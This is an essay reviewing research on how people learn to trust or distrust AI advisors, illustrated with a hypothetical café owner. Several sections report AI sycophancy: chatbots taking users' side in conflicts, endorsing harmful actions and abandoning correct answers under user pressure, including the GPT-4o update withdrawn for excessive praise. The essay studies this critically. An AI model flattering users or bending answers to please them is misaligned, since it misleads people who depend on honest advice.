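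Learning the outcomes raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts had a smaller effect that was not reliable. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that feedback matters, but it is weaker evidence of calibrated reliance. Everyone saw the same AI, which was on average more accurate than people, so the experiments can't show whether feedback would have lowered reliance on a poor one. The participants' own predictions also improved only modestly. It is hard to judge a 60% forecast from a single second date, so some participants may just have been reassured by seeing the AI get a few right.

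*The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six credit-rating studies in which Kyootai Lee and colleagues followed people over 30 decisions in three sessions. Participants estimated a company's credit rating, saw an AI's suggestion and decided whether to adjust. As they received feedback on their own accuracy and the AI's, they relied on the AI more and their ratings became more accurate. They still stayed too close to their own first estimates, and slightly more so when the advisor was human. People who moved further towards the AI's suggestion made smaller errors.

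Participants' first estimates, made before they saw the AI's suggestion, also moved closer to the AI's over time. This was useful because the AI was good at the task, but it complicates the measurement. Weight of advice measures only how far someone moves after hearing the advice, so it misses what they absorbed from earlier advice. After a year of asking the chatbot about business, the woman may find that it rarely changes her mind, partly because it helped form her opinions.

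### From small questions to large ones

The first premise therefore holds for questions with prompt, clear answers. People follow good advisors more than poor ones once they know who was right, even though they start out too hopeful and hold on to bad advisors too long. The woman will get this kind of feedback on many small matters, such as the licence fee.

The risk is that she will apply what she learns to different kinds of questions. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, a chatbot that had been right four times persuaded 67% of students who knew its record to abandon a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who didn't know it. Accurate feedback had made students easier to mislead, and they had no way of knowing that the fifth question was different. The woman may not be able to tell either when she goes from asking about fees to asking whether to open the café at all.

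She has no prompt feedback on that larger question, and the evidence that people learn without it is mixed. The participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) received an AI's recommendations but no explicit feedback, and as a group they showed no learning over time. Their response to a recommendation seemed to depend partly on whether it confirmed what they already believed. Jones and colleagues also cite an experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people without feedback did distinguish good advisors from poor ones, apparently by trusting those who confidently agreed with them. Jones and colleagues deliberately removed that cue by having every advisor agree with the student exactly half the time in the first four conversations, a restriction that chatbots outside the laboratory don't have.

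## Why agreement is mistaken for accuracy

Someone who never finds out whether an advisor was right can still judge it by comparing its answers with her own opinions, as the people in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiment seem to have done. This works because a person and an advisor who are both usually right will usually agree. It fails when the advisor hears her opinion first and adjusts its answer to match.

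### Grading an advisor by one's own opinion

Suppose the woman with the café plan asks a chatbot a series of yes-or-no questions on which she already has a view, such as whether her street gets enough passing trade. She knows her views are right 70% of the time. She thinks good advisors are right 80% of the time and poor ones 50%, and that their mistakes are independent of hers.

A good advisor agrees with her when they are both right or both wrong:

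chance of agreement = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

A poor advisor agrees with her half the time. Agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.62/0.50 = 1.24, and disagreement 0.38/0.50 = 0.76. Agreement is slightly stronger evidence than a good outcome was in the earlier example, and she gets it as soon as she reads the answer. She will need about 90 questions on average to become 95% sure which kind of advisor she has, and a regular user could ask that many within a few months.

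How much she learns depends on how much she already knows. If she is right with probability p and a good advisor with probability q, agreement has a likelihood ratio of

1 + (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

If her own views are no better than guesses, p is 0.5, the ratio is 1, and she learns nothing from agreement. She can grade the chatbot best on subjects she already knows well, where she needs its help least.

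The method also leads her to trust an advisor that always agrees with her more than one that is always right. If she starts from an even chance that the chatbot is good, ten agreements in ten questions raise her confidence to about 90%. An honest good advisor agrees about six times in ten, which raises it only to about 55%. An advisor that was never wrong would agree seven times in ten, because she is wrong the other three times, and would raise her confidence to 66%.

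| Advisor | Agreements in ten | Her belief that it is good | The same, if she thinks she is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 5 | 43% | 21% |
| Honest, right 80% of the time | 6 | 55% | 43% |
| Honest, never wrong | 7 | 66% | 69% |
| Often flatters | 8 | 76% | 86% |
| Always agrees | 10 | 90% | 98% |

In the last column, she is still right 70% of the time but thinks she is right 90% of the time. She then marks the honest good advisor down for contradicting her and concludes that it is probably poor. Jones and colleagues' participants were often overconfident in this way.

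### When the advisor may agree with anything

The flatterer does so well only because the woman has considered just two kinds of advisor. She has not considered one that agrees with anything, which would be certain to agree ten times out of ten, while even a good advisor has less than a 1% chance of doing so.

Suppose she had initially given a 10% chance that the chatbot was a flatterer and split the rest evenly between good and poor. After ten agreements, she should think there is a 96% chance that it is a flatterer and only a 4% chance that it is good. If she had initially given flattery a 1% chance, she should now think it 68% likely, and her confidence that the chatbot is good should have fallen from about 50% to 28%. A flatterer is right 70% of the time only because she is, so its agreement gives her no reason to be more confident that her answer is right.

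The same point comes out of a model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare with its main rival. In this model, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, and a random source says yes with probability a. If c is someone's confidence in a claim and t is her trust that the source is reliable, then after the source endorses the claim:

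new trust = c × t / (c × t + (1 − t) × a)

An endorsement raises her trust only if c, her confidence in the claim, is greater than a, the probability that an unreliable source would endorse it. If she is 70% sure of the claim, starts with even odds on the source and takes a to be 0.5, her trust rises to 58%. If she thinks an unreliable source would say yes to everything, a is 1 and the endorsement lowers her trust to 41%. Merdes and colleagues follow Bovens and Hartmann in using 0.5 as the default, which is sensible for a source that guesses but much too low for one that flatters.

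A user who considers that a chatbot might agree with everything to flatter them can still miss a more moderate flatterer. Over ten questions, a chatbot that always agrees is about 120 times as likely as a good advisor to agree on all ten. But a chatbot that agrees 80% of the time whatever the facts is only about twice as likely as a good advisor to agree on exactly eight, so ten questions barely distinguish the two.

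### How opinion and trust reinforce each other

So far the woman's opinions have not changed while she used them to grade the chatbot, but the chatbot's answers will change them too. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) distinguishes two ways of judging a source. With outcome-based updating, people compare its reports with what turned out to be true, as they can with a pregnancy test. With belief-based updating, they compare its reports with what they currently believe. If a stranger says the Earth is flat, a listener may become slightly less sure that it is round, but will mostly conclude that the stranger is unreliable. Merdes and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that ordinary people do something like this in simple tasks.

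The philosopher Erik Olsson's model of belief-based updating revises both beliefs at once. If r is how often she expects the source to be right, an endorsement changes her confidence in the claim as follows:

new confidence = r × c / (r × c + (1 − r) × (1 − c))

After a person hears a report, her trust in the source rises or falls depending on how well the report fits the confidence she had beforehand.

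Suppose the chatbot tells the woman five times in a month that the café is a good idea. She starts out 70% confident in the plan and 50% confident that the chatbot is good, so she expects it to be right 65% of the time. The first answer raises her confidence in the plan to 81% and in the chatbot to 55%. When she asks again, she judges the chatbot by an opinion it has already strengthened, so its second endorsement counts for more. After five answers, she is 99% sure of the plan and 86% sure of the chatbot. In Olsson's model, every report counts as new evidence, even when they all come from one source. If the last four answers only repeated the first, her confidence should have stayed at 81% and 55%.

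Simulations suggest that judging sources this way is often no better than not judging them at all. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares several strategies for estimating the quality of evidence and identifies conditions under which none of them helps. In some of these simulations, summarised by von Sydow and colleagues, each simulated person received ten reports from a source of unknown quality. Some revised their trust in the source as the reports came in, while others kept it fixed. When the source was better than chance, those who revised their trust ended up with beliefs about as accurate as the others', or slightly less accurate. They did somewhat better only when they started with some knowledge of the subject.

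Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither Olsson's model nor Bovens and Hartmann's solves the basic problem. To find out whether a source is reliable, people need true beliefs about its subject, but they often need a reliable source to get those beliefs.

A small bias in someone's own judgment can also grow into a large error about whom to trust. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model people who follow news sources on questions whose answers they never learn. They check each source against their own reasoning, which they know to be rough but wrongly believe to be free of political slant. In the simplest version, their long-run trust in a source is

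trust = source's accuracy + (own bias × source's bias) / accuracy of own reasoning

Accuracy here is the correlation with the truth, and bias is the correlation with one political side's position. Suppose a person's reasoning has an accuracy of 0.3 and a bias of 0.2. She will correctly give a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.7 a trust of 0.7. But she will give a source with an accuracy of only 0.3 and a bias of 0.7 in her direction a trust of 0.3 + (0.2 × 0.7)/0.3, or about 0.77, which is more than she gives the neutral source.

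The last term grows as her own reasoning gets worse, because she expects even an excellent source to agree only loosely with rough reasoning. A little extra agreement then looks like a sign of great accuracy. The same arithmetic applies to slants that aren't political, which for the woman could be a weakness for stories about people who left the office and did well.

Gentzkow and colleagues show that seeing a wide range of sources may not correct this mistake and can make it worse. They also show that someone who trusted nothing, including her own reasoning, could never learn which sources to trust. So the woman can't be blamed for judging by her own opinion, since she has nothing else to start from.

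A chatbot can do better under this method than any source in the model. Gentzkow and colleagues assume that a source shares at most a person's slant and otherwise makes its own mistakes. A chatbot that has read the woman's message can copy both her slant and her random mistakes. In an extension of the model, people are unsure how well they reason, and they become overconfident when a source matches their reasoning more closely than their real ability could explain. Flattery might therefore raise the woman's opinion of both the chatbot and her own judgment.

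### Experiments with agreeable advisors

Agreement and accuracy usually go together, so researchers have to vary them separately to find out which one people respond to, as Lu and Yin did in 2021. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) reuses data from one of their experiments, in which an AI model agreed with people either 80% or 50% of the time and was right either 80% or 50% of the time. Lu and Yin found that people who had no information about a model's performance relied on it more if it had agreed with them on the cases they felt sure about.

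The main evidence on personal advice comes from Cheng and colleagues, who ran three experiments on sycophancy in personal conflicts, including the one on warm and neutral replies. Two of them, with 1,605 people in all, used conflicts posted on the discussion site Reddit in which readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Participants imagined being the poster and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. By the readers' standard, the agreeable reply was inaccurate. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI over eight turns.

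In all three experiments, people trusted the AI more when it took their side. In the real-conflict experiment and the one on warmth, they rated its competence 6% to 8% higher and its integrity 6% to 9% higher, and were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. Discussing their own conflict with the agreeable AI also made people rate themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to make amends.

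General scepticism about AI didn't stop people from being swayed by its agreement. In one experiment, participants who believed an AI had written a reply trusted the writer less and thought the reply was worse than those who believed a person had written it, but agreement swayed both groups just as much. Participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The gains in trust are modest and follow a single conversation. The flattering AI was compared with one that disapproved of what the person had done, so some of the gap may reflect lower trust in the disapproving AI rather than higher trust in the flattering one. When people discussed their own conflicts, nobody knew who had really been in the wrong, so some of the agreement may have been deserved.

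### Liking the conversation and trusting the advice

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of the disapproving critic by adding a neutral AI, which offered several points of view without taking sides. In their longest study, 1,364 American adults had either no AI conversations or 12 over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. Those who talked to an AI chose from 16 topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, all designed so that uncritical approval could do some harm.

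People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. This preference was weaker with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it appeared early and lasted throughout the study. People also felt more understood by the sycophantic AI over the weeks, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations.

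It is less clear that people with the sycophantic AI thought its advice was more accurate. They were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral AI. The shift in whom they wanted to ask was associated with feeling understood, finding the conversations helpful and being in a better mood. In a separate study of 391 people, the sycophantic AI scored much higher than the neutral one for emotional support and encouragement, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

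Another 500 people tried all three kinds of AI, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who picked it tended to say it had understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful, and the people who picked the challenging AI more often called its advice the most objective.

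This is a problem for the five-step argument, because people may go back to a flattering chatbot without overrating it. The woman could realize that her chatbot's praise carries no information and still open it every evening because she enjoys talking to it. Even so, she might come to rely more on its advice. Participants with the sycophantic AI also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those with the neutral AI, so reliance can apparently grow even when people don't rate the advice any higher.

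### More flattery doesn't always win more trust

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether more agreement produces more trust, as it should if agreement alone produces trust. They used four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, and the other three had hidden instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. All four scored 53% to 54% on a general knowledge test. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 82% of its answers right, the one without special instructions with 60%, the mildly sycophantic one with 45% and the strongly sycophantic one with 9%.

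Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each talk to one of the versions about three policy questions, such as a four-day working week. On a five-point scale, the objective version averaged 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the ordinary version. People also found the objective version less respectful than any of the others, although it had been instructed to be respectful. But the two sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one on trust, satisfaction or respect.

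The ordinary version may already have been so agreeable that more flattery added nothing, or people may discount flattery once it becomes obvious. The study can't separate these explanations, and it can't show whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or the way it expressed it. It also doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but measured trust in policy discussions, which have no agreed answer.

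Some people choose an advisor that contradicts them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in Britain and the United States a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. One was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisors answered each dilemma. For someone who put friendship above achievement, they might have replied as follows:

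- Go, because being there shows that you care.
- Go, because it will strengthen your reputation.
- Stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overstretching yourself.

Participants said which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. In 40% of cases, they picked the one that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of what those values suggested. In 31%, they picked the advisor that matched both their values and the decision those values suggested, and in 29% they picked the one that matched only the decision.

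This counts against the idea that people simply want an advisor to approve their choice. But Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking, so some participants may have picked the "opposite" advice because they agreed with it. The dilemmas were also other people's, and it is easier to enjoy a good counterargument about someone else's problem than about one's own. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, where people brought their own problems, most chose the AI that agreed with them. The preference for the contrary advisor also disappeared when Park's participants chose advisors for new tasks without seeing the answers first.

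### Users who notice

Some users do notice flattery and resent it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) is based on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Many users recognized flattery by stock phrases, such as praise for the question before every answer. Others ran small experiments. One person proposed weak business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it approved them all. Other users posed as somebody else, put the same question to a rival chatbot, or noticed that the answer reversed when they reworded the question.

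These tests work because they show how the advisor responds when the user is wrong, which is what separates a good advisor from a flatterer. The user also doesn't have to wait for an outcome. If the woman submits a plan she knows is bad and the chatbot praises it, she learns more than she would if it agreed with ten plans she believes in.

People can lose much of their trust in a chatbot when they notice that it is flattering them. One user complained that ChatGPT said he was correct whenever he pushed back, so he could no longer trust its judgment. Another gave up a project after realising that their confidence in it came from flattery. Noshin and colleagues also cite experiments in which sycophancy reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because people found the combination insincere. Cheng and colleagues found weaker evidence of this effect, in that taking a user's side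 raised the user's trust in the AI's integrity less when the reply was also warm.

The forum posts can't show how common any of this is, because Noshin and colleagues searched for words connected with flattery and so mostly found people who had already noticed it. By a rough count of words, about 9% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy, while about 10% was positive about it or about related behaviour. Some users said the affirmation had helped them through a crisis.

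The best-known case of users noticing an AI's flattery began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, after users complained that it praised nearly everything. Cheng and colleagues cite a BBC report whose headline described the update as "dangerously" sycophantic.

Users noticed the sycophancy because the praise was out of proportion to what they had typed. They can't have noticed it from the results of the advice, because hardly any decision about a job, an illness or a marriage produces a result in three days. So people can detect gross sycophancy without feedback. The episode is less reassuring about milder forms, which look much more like the behaviour of a good advisor. The complaints that Noshin and colleagues collected all date from after the withdrawal.

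### How sycophantic newer models are

The most widely quoted figures on how often models agree with users come from models that newer ones have replaced. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and some from Meta's Llama 3 family, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit readers had decided that someone was in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of actions involving deception, lawbreaking or other harm.

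In Naveed and Fain's more recent tests, GPT-5.4-mini was still quite sycophantic without being told to be. In replies to requests for advice and similar messages, it validated the user 78% of the time and accepted the user's framing 50% of the time. When users said they really liked a piece of work, its feedback was more positive in 95% of the comparisons that weren't tied. These measures differ from Cheng and colleagues', so they can't show whether models have improved. GPT-5.4-mini is also a small model, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.

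Some of this validation may have been ordinary kindness. A stricter test is to describe the same conflict from each side in turn. GPT-5.4-mini told both people that they were not in the wrong in 25% of 1,591 conflicts. The version instructed to be objective still did so in 19%, so either the instructions removed only part of the problem or neither person is much to blame in many of the conflicts.

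Anthropic's figure of 9% for Claude's guidance conversations is not directly comparable with the much higher test figures, because it comes from ordinary conversations, while many of the test questions were designed to elicit agreement. Claude's sycophancy rate for relationship advice fell, which suggests that companies can reduce sycophancy when they try.

When users stated an opinion before asking a question, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with them 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions. A neutral model would agree 50% of the time. If the woman stated her view before each question and her chatbot agreed eight times in ten, her method would raise her confidence that it was a good advisor from 50% to 76%, compared with only 66% for the advisor that was never wrong.

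## How trust falls and recovers after bad advice

If the café closes, or the woman discovers that the chatbot got the rent wrong, she will probably trust it less. How much less depends partly on whether she thinks it failed in competence, because it lacked the knowledge or skill to advise her well, or in honesty, because it told her something other than its best assessment. People react differently to these two kinds of failure, and to what an advisor says or does afterward to regain trust, which is called trust repair.

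### Competence and honesty

Incompetence is often limited to one subject. If the chatbot misreads a clause in the lease, the woman should check what it says about other contracts, but she can keep asking it about menus. If it lies to her, her doubt is harder to limit to one subject, because she no longer knows which of its other answers were sincere.

Sycophancy doesn't fit neatly into either category. A chatbot that praises her plan because she likes it may not intend to deceive her, but its mistakes resemble a dishonest advisor's. They all lean towards what she wants to hear, so they don't cancel out over many questions. She should discount its approval of anything she has shown she wants, but she can still believe it about the licence fee.

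Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, explain why people forgive incompetence more easily than dishonesty. Most people assume that only a skilled person can perform well but that anyone can have a bad day, so they treat one failure as weak evidence of low skill. They also assume that a dishonest person may behave well when it pays but that an honest person doesn't cheat, so they see someone who steals once as dishonest for years.

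This reasoning can be sound. Suppose honest advisors knowingly mislead people in 1% of conversations and dishonest ones in 30%. It then takes about ten honest conversations to make up for one lie.

### Apologies and denials

Kim and colleagues tested whether the best response to an accusation depends on what the person is accused of. They asked 200 students to imagine hiring a tax accountant and showed them a video of a job interview. The recruiter said the applicant had reportedly filed a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, and others that she had understated the income on purpose. She then either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics. The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales.

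| Accusation | Response | Her integrity | Likelihood of hiring her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules | apology | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Didn't know the rules | denial | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Did it on purpose | apology | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Did it on purpose | denial | 4.39 | 4.45 |

In an experiment about an applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return, apologising worked better when the accusation was ignorance, and denial worked better when it was dishonesty. The tax return was the same in every version, so the applicant's prospects depended heavily on which motive people attributed to her. Fuoli and colleagues report in *Denial outperforms apology* that later experiments have consistently found the same pattern.

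Neither response fully repaired the damage. In a pilot study with 71 other students, the accusation of deliberate misfiling cut the likelihood of hiring her from 4.84 to 2.00. In the main study, even a denial raised it only to 4.45.

A second experiment, with 444 students, added a memo reporting that an official investigation had either found the applicant guilty or cleared her. When she had misfiled on purpose, students rated her integrity about the same whether she had lied about it (2.72) or confessed (2.63). Kim and colleagues conclude that people hardly punish false denials, but students were much less willing to hire the applicant if she had lied (2.82) than if she had confessed (4.07).

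### Promises and later conduct

The students in those experiments judged a stranger who had done them no harm. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) studied 262 people who believed that a partner had let them down in a game for money. In each of seven rounds, a player could keep $6 or pass it to the partner, who received triple the amount, $18, and decided how much to return. The researchers had fixed the partner's choices in advance, with nothing returned in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one.

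Before the first two rounds, half the players also received deceptive messages saying that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, the partner sent an apology, a promise to return $9 from then on, both, or neither.

When the partner hadn't lied, trust recovered well once the partner started to cooperate. Among players who got no promise or apology, earlier lies lowered the estimated long-run chance of passing the money by 37 percentage points. A promise raised the rate of passing in the third round by 58 points when there had been no lies, but by only about 7 after lies. Even without lies, the promise made little difference by the sixth round, because by then the partner's behavior had persuaded players who had received no promise to pass the money too. The apology alone had no significant effect. It included no explanation, compensation or promise, whereas the applicant in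 Kim's video promised that the mistake wouldn't happen again.

The promise had a more lasting effect on how trustworthy people said their partner was than on how much they relied on that partner. At the end, players who had received a promise and no lies rated their partner's trustworthiness at 4.77 out of 7, compared with 3.48 for those who had received neither a promise nor lies. By then, the two groups relied on their partner about equally.

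Schweitzer and colleagues point out that their design favoured the recovery of trust, because players saw what the partner would have returned even when they kept the money. A woman who stops consulting her chatbot gets no such information, so her low opinion of it persists, which is the hot stove effect. If she goes back, she may wait years for the next important result. In the game, a promise raised trust at once, and the partner's later conduct justified it. If her chatbot promises to be more careful about rents, her trust rises at once, but she doesn't get the later rounds that would test the promise.

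### When machines make mistakes

People seem to lose patience with machines that fail repeatedly. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot that kept making mistakes. After three mistakes and three attempts at repair, none of these strategies could fully restore trust, according to the University of Michigan. *When Robots Say No* (2025) notes that the robot's next mistake may have come before trust had time to recover. The study is therefore better evidence about repair attempts followed by more mistakes than about how trust recovers once a machine has improved. Promises may be especially risky, since *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which a robot lost more trust by breaking a promise than by failing after simpler attempts at repair.

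The evidence is mixed on whether a single apology repairs trust. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) reviewed earlier research on robots and found three studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they didn't.

The timing of a mistake can matter as well as its size. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people played either military operators or social media moderators and reviewed 14 images with an AI that flagged dangerous content. For most of them, the AI raised one false alarm, either minor or severe, at the start, at the end or at a random point. The rest saw no mistakes. Everyone then rated their trust in the AI on a five-point scale.

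Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, after a severe mistake on the last image. A minor mistake in the same place left it at 3.35. One participant said the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The significant differences between individual groups were all in the military version. When participants who saw no mistakes were excluded, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08), so late, severe mistakes may not be especially damaging to trust.

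It is reasonable to trust an AI less after a severe mistake, because severe mistakes do more harm and may reveal a deeper fault. Reacting more strongly to recent mistakes is harder to justify. If an AI's quality is fixed, Bayes' rule gives the same final estimate whether a mistake comes first or last, because the likelihood ratios have the same product in any order. Recent mistakes should count for more only if the AI may have changed. This could apply to a chatbot whose model the company has just replaced, but a change was unlikely within 14 images. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this reaction to recent mistakes by arranging an AI's output so that a session ends with good advice.

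Studies disagree about whether early or late mistakes damage trust more. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* describes a study in which early mistakes did more damage and users generally forgave late ones. A small student study presented by the Berlin University Alliance found that people rated an AI as less trustworthy after a late mistake than after an early one, but gave its advice the same weight. Some of the conflict may come from when researchers measure trust. A late mistake is still fresh when people fill in the questionnaire, while an early one has had more time to make them wary of the AI.

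Experience with a chatbot's later answers can repair trust, but only slowly. In a trivia experiment by PNNL (2025), a US government laboratory, trust in a language model dropped immediately after a mistake, then recovered far more slowly than people's ratings of how reliable the answers were. None of the three repair strategies tested worked better than the others. This kind of recovery also depends on users noticing that the answers have improved, which Pareek and colleagues (2024) point out they may be unable to do when the AI has much more expertise in the subject than they do.

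### Chatbots that correct themselves

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) tested a chatbot that admitted its own mistake. They had 120 people talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then stated a common health myth, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew itself, a web page, or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim.

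All three corrections reduced belief in the myth about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew made the correction, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry did and 4.76 when the web page did. Ratings of Drew's expertise showed a similar gap.

Sen and Lee conclude that the chatbot Drew avoided losing credibility only when it corrected its own mistake. Their design can't quite establish this, because they didn't measure trust before the mistake or include a group that never learned of it. Their results do show that people think better of a chatbot that catches its own mistake. This is sensible, because finding a mistake takes some ability. The same reasoning wouldn't apply to a chatbot that backs down only after the user complains.

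Explanations may do more than apologies to keep people using a chatbot. TU Dortmund reports an experiment in which 261 people saw a conversational AI fail and then try to regain their trust. Human-like responses, such as apologies, restored stated trust about as well as explanations of the AI's output, but significantly more people kept using the AI after an explanation. This helps people calibrate their trust only if the explanation is true and the AI is worth using.

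Some philosophers doubt that a chatbot can apologise at all. *Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots only echo what people say when they apologise, and that they probably aren't the kind of moral agents whose apologies could matter. This ethical argument also bears on whether an apology is evidence that later advice will be better. A human advisor who apologises accepts some blame and may feel bound to do better, but a chatbot that keeps no memory of the conversation can't act on its apology the next time the user asks for advice.

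### Four ways the café could turn out

Whether an apology helps depends on whether the advice was bad. The advice would be good if the chatbot asked about the woman's savings, got the rent right and told her that seven in ten cafés like hers do well. It would be poor if the chatbot approved her plan without noticing a clause that doubles the rent in the third year. The café could succeed or fail by chance after either kind of advice.

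| Case | How her trust should move | How it tends to move | What an apology does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice, bad luck: roadworks close the street | down slightly, or not at all if she has checked the advice | down too far | may undo the overreaction, but admits a mistake that nobody made |
| Good advice, good luck: an office opens next door | up slightly | up too far | nothing, because she has no complaint |
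| Poor advice, good luck: the landlord never enforces the clause | down sharply if she finds the clause | up | nothing, unless the chatbot volunteers it |
| Poor advice, bad luck: the rent doubles in a wet summer | down sharply | down, though perhaps not far enough | may restore trust that the chatbot doesn't deserve |

If she sees only the result, she can't tell the two bad-luck cases apart. By the earlier arithmetic, a failure should lower her confidence in the chatbot only from 50% to 44%. Discovering the clause should lower it to about 9%, even if the café is full, assuming good advisors miss such a clause 5% of the time and poor ones 50%.

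The third column is based mostly on the experiments on outcome bias, and newer work on advice has similar results. *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) studied experts working with an AI assistant and found that the outcome of the advice affected trust more than anything else. But nobody has tested the four cases with a chatbot and a real-life decision. People who start out optimistic may also excuse a real mistake as bad luck, as Leong and Zaki's participants did with their financial advisors, so trust may fall too little in the last case.

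Poor advice followed by good luck is the most troubling case, because her trust rises when it should fall. She has no reason to complain, so the chatbot isn't prompted to apologize. A chatbot that reread the lease and pointed out the clause unprompted would help her. Drew's ratings suggest that it might lose less trust this way than if she heard about the mistake elsewhere.

### Whether repair makes trust more accurate

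Trust repair can be worthwhile when people have overreacted. Suppose the roadworks ruin the café and the woman's confidence in a good chatbot drops to 25% when it should drop only to 44%. If a few sympathetic words bring it back to 40%, they make her more accurate and may stop her from abandoning the chatbot. An explanation would be better still. If the chatbot reminded her that it had expected three cafés in ten to fail, she could check this against the original conversation and wouldn't conclude that the plan had been foolish.

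The same apology does harm when she has good reason to be suspicious. If she has found the missed clause and her confidence has rightly fallen to 9%, an apology that only makes her feel better raises her confidence above what the evidence supports. An apology also tells an angry user that she is right, which a sycophantic chatbot would do anyway. In Naveed and Fain's tests, a user who kept pressing for a wrong answer could often get one, so a chatbot may well apologise for sound advice.

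The woman can therefore learn more or less from an apology depending on when her chatbot apologises. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the café failed through bad advice or bad luck. If the chatbot apologises after 95% of complaints in both cases, an apology gives her no evidence about the cause. If it apologises after 80% of its real mistakes but only 10% of failures caused by bad luck, she should put the chance that the advice was bad at 89% after an apology and 18% without one.

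So an informative apology would often reduce her trust in the chatbot's advice on that subject, while giving her a reason to think the chatbot is honest. Companies that judge an apology by how much trust it wins back are likely to prefer uninformative apologies. On current evidence, attempts to repair trust seem more likely to help her calibrate it when they name a specific mistake or give reasons she can check, and when they come before she complains. Expressing general regret after a complaint has little benefit beyond comforting her.

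### Sticking to advice and revising it

An advisor who finds a mistake has to change the advice, which can also reduce trust. In *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) argue that people distrust experts who never change their advice for seeming biased, and those who do change it for seeming not to know enough.

In one experiment, 262 participants took part in a guessing game. A hidden pot was blue or red, and three of its five balls matched its colour. In each round, an advisor drew three balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, then named a colour. A guesser saw only the advisor's answer and guessed the pot's colour. The pot stayed the same for 10 or 20 rounds, and nobody learned its colour until the end. In some groups, the advisor might be biased, earning money whenever the guesser chose a particular colour.

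In theory, guessers with no other information should always follow the advice, because an honest advisor is more likely to be right than wrong and a biased one is equally likely to favour either colour. But when a human advisor might be biased, guessers followed the advice only about 75% of the time. They were less likely to follow it just after it had changed or when the advisor had given the same answer for many rounds.

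Guessers were warier of advice that had just changed, even though such advice can be more reliable than advice that stays the same. Suppose half the advisors are honest, biased ones never change their answer, and honest ones change only when the balls drawn so far favour the other colour. An advisor who switches from red to blue in the second round must be honest and must have seen exactly two more blue balls than red. The pot then has a 69% chance of being blue. If the advisor says blue in both rounds, the chance is only 59%, because the advisor may be biased.

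Guessers understood part of this. After the game, those whose advisors had changed their answers more often were more likely to think their advisors were unbiased. They apparently thought these advisors were honest but doubted their competence.

Guessers who could also draw their own ball each round were better at rejecting wrong advice, so even weak private information helped them check the advice. Without such information, guessers had trouble telling an honest mistake from manipulation, much as the students in Jones and colleagues' study couldn't tell that their chatbot's errors were deliberate.

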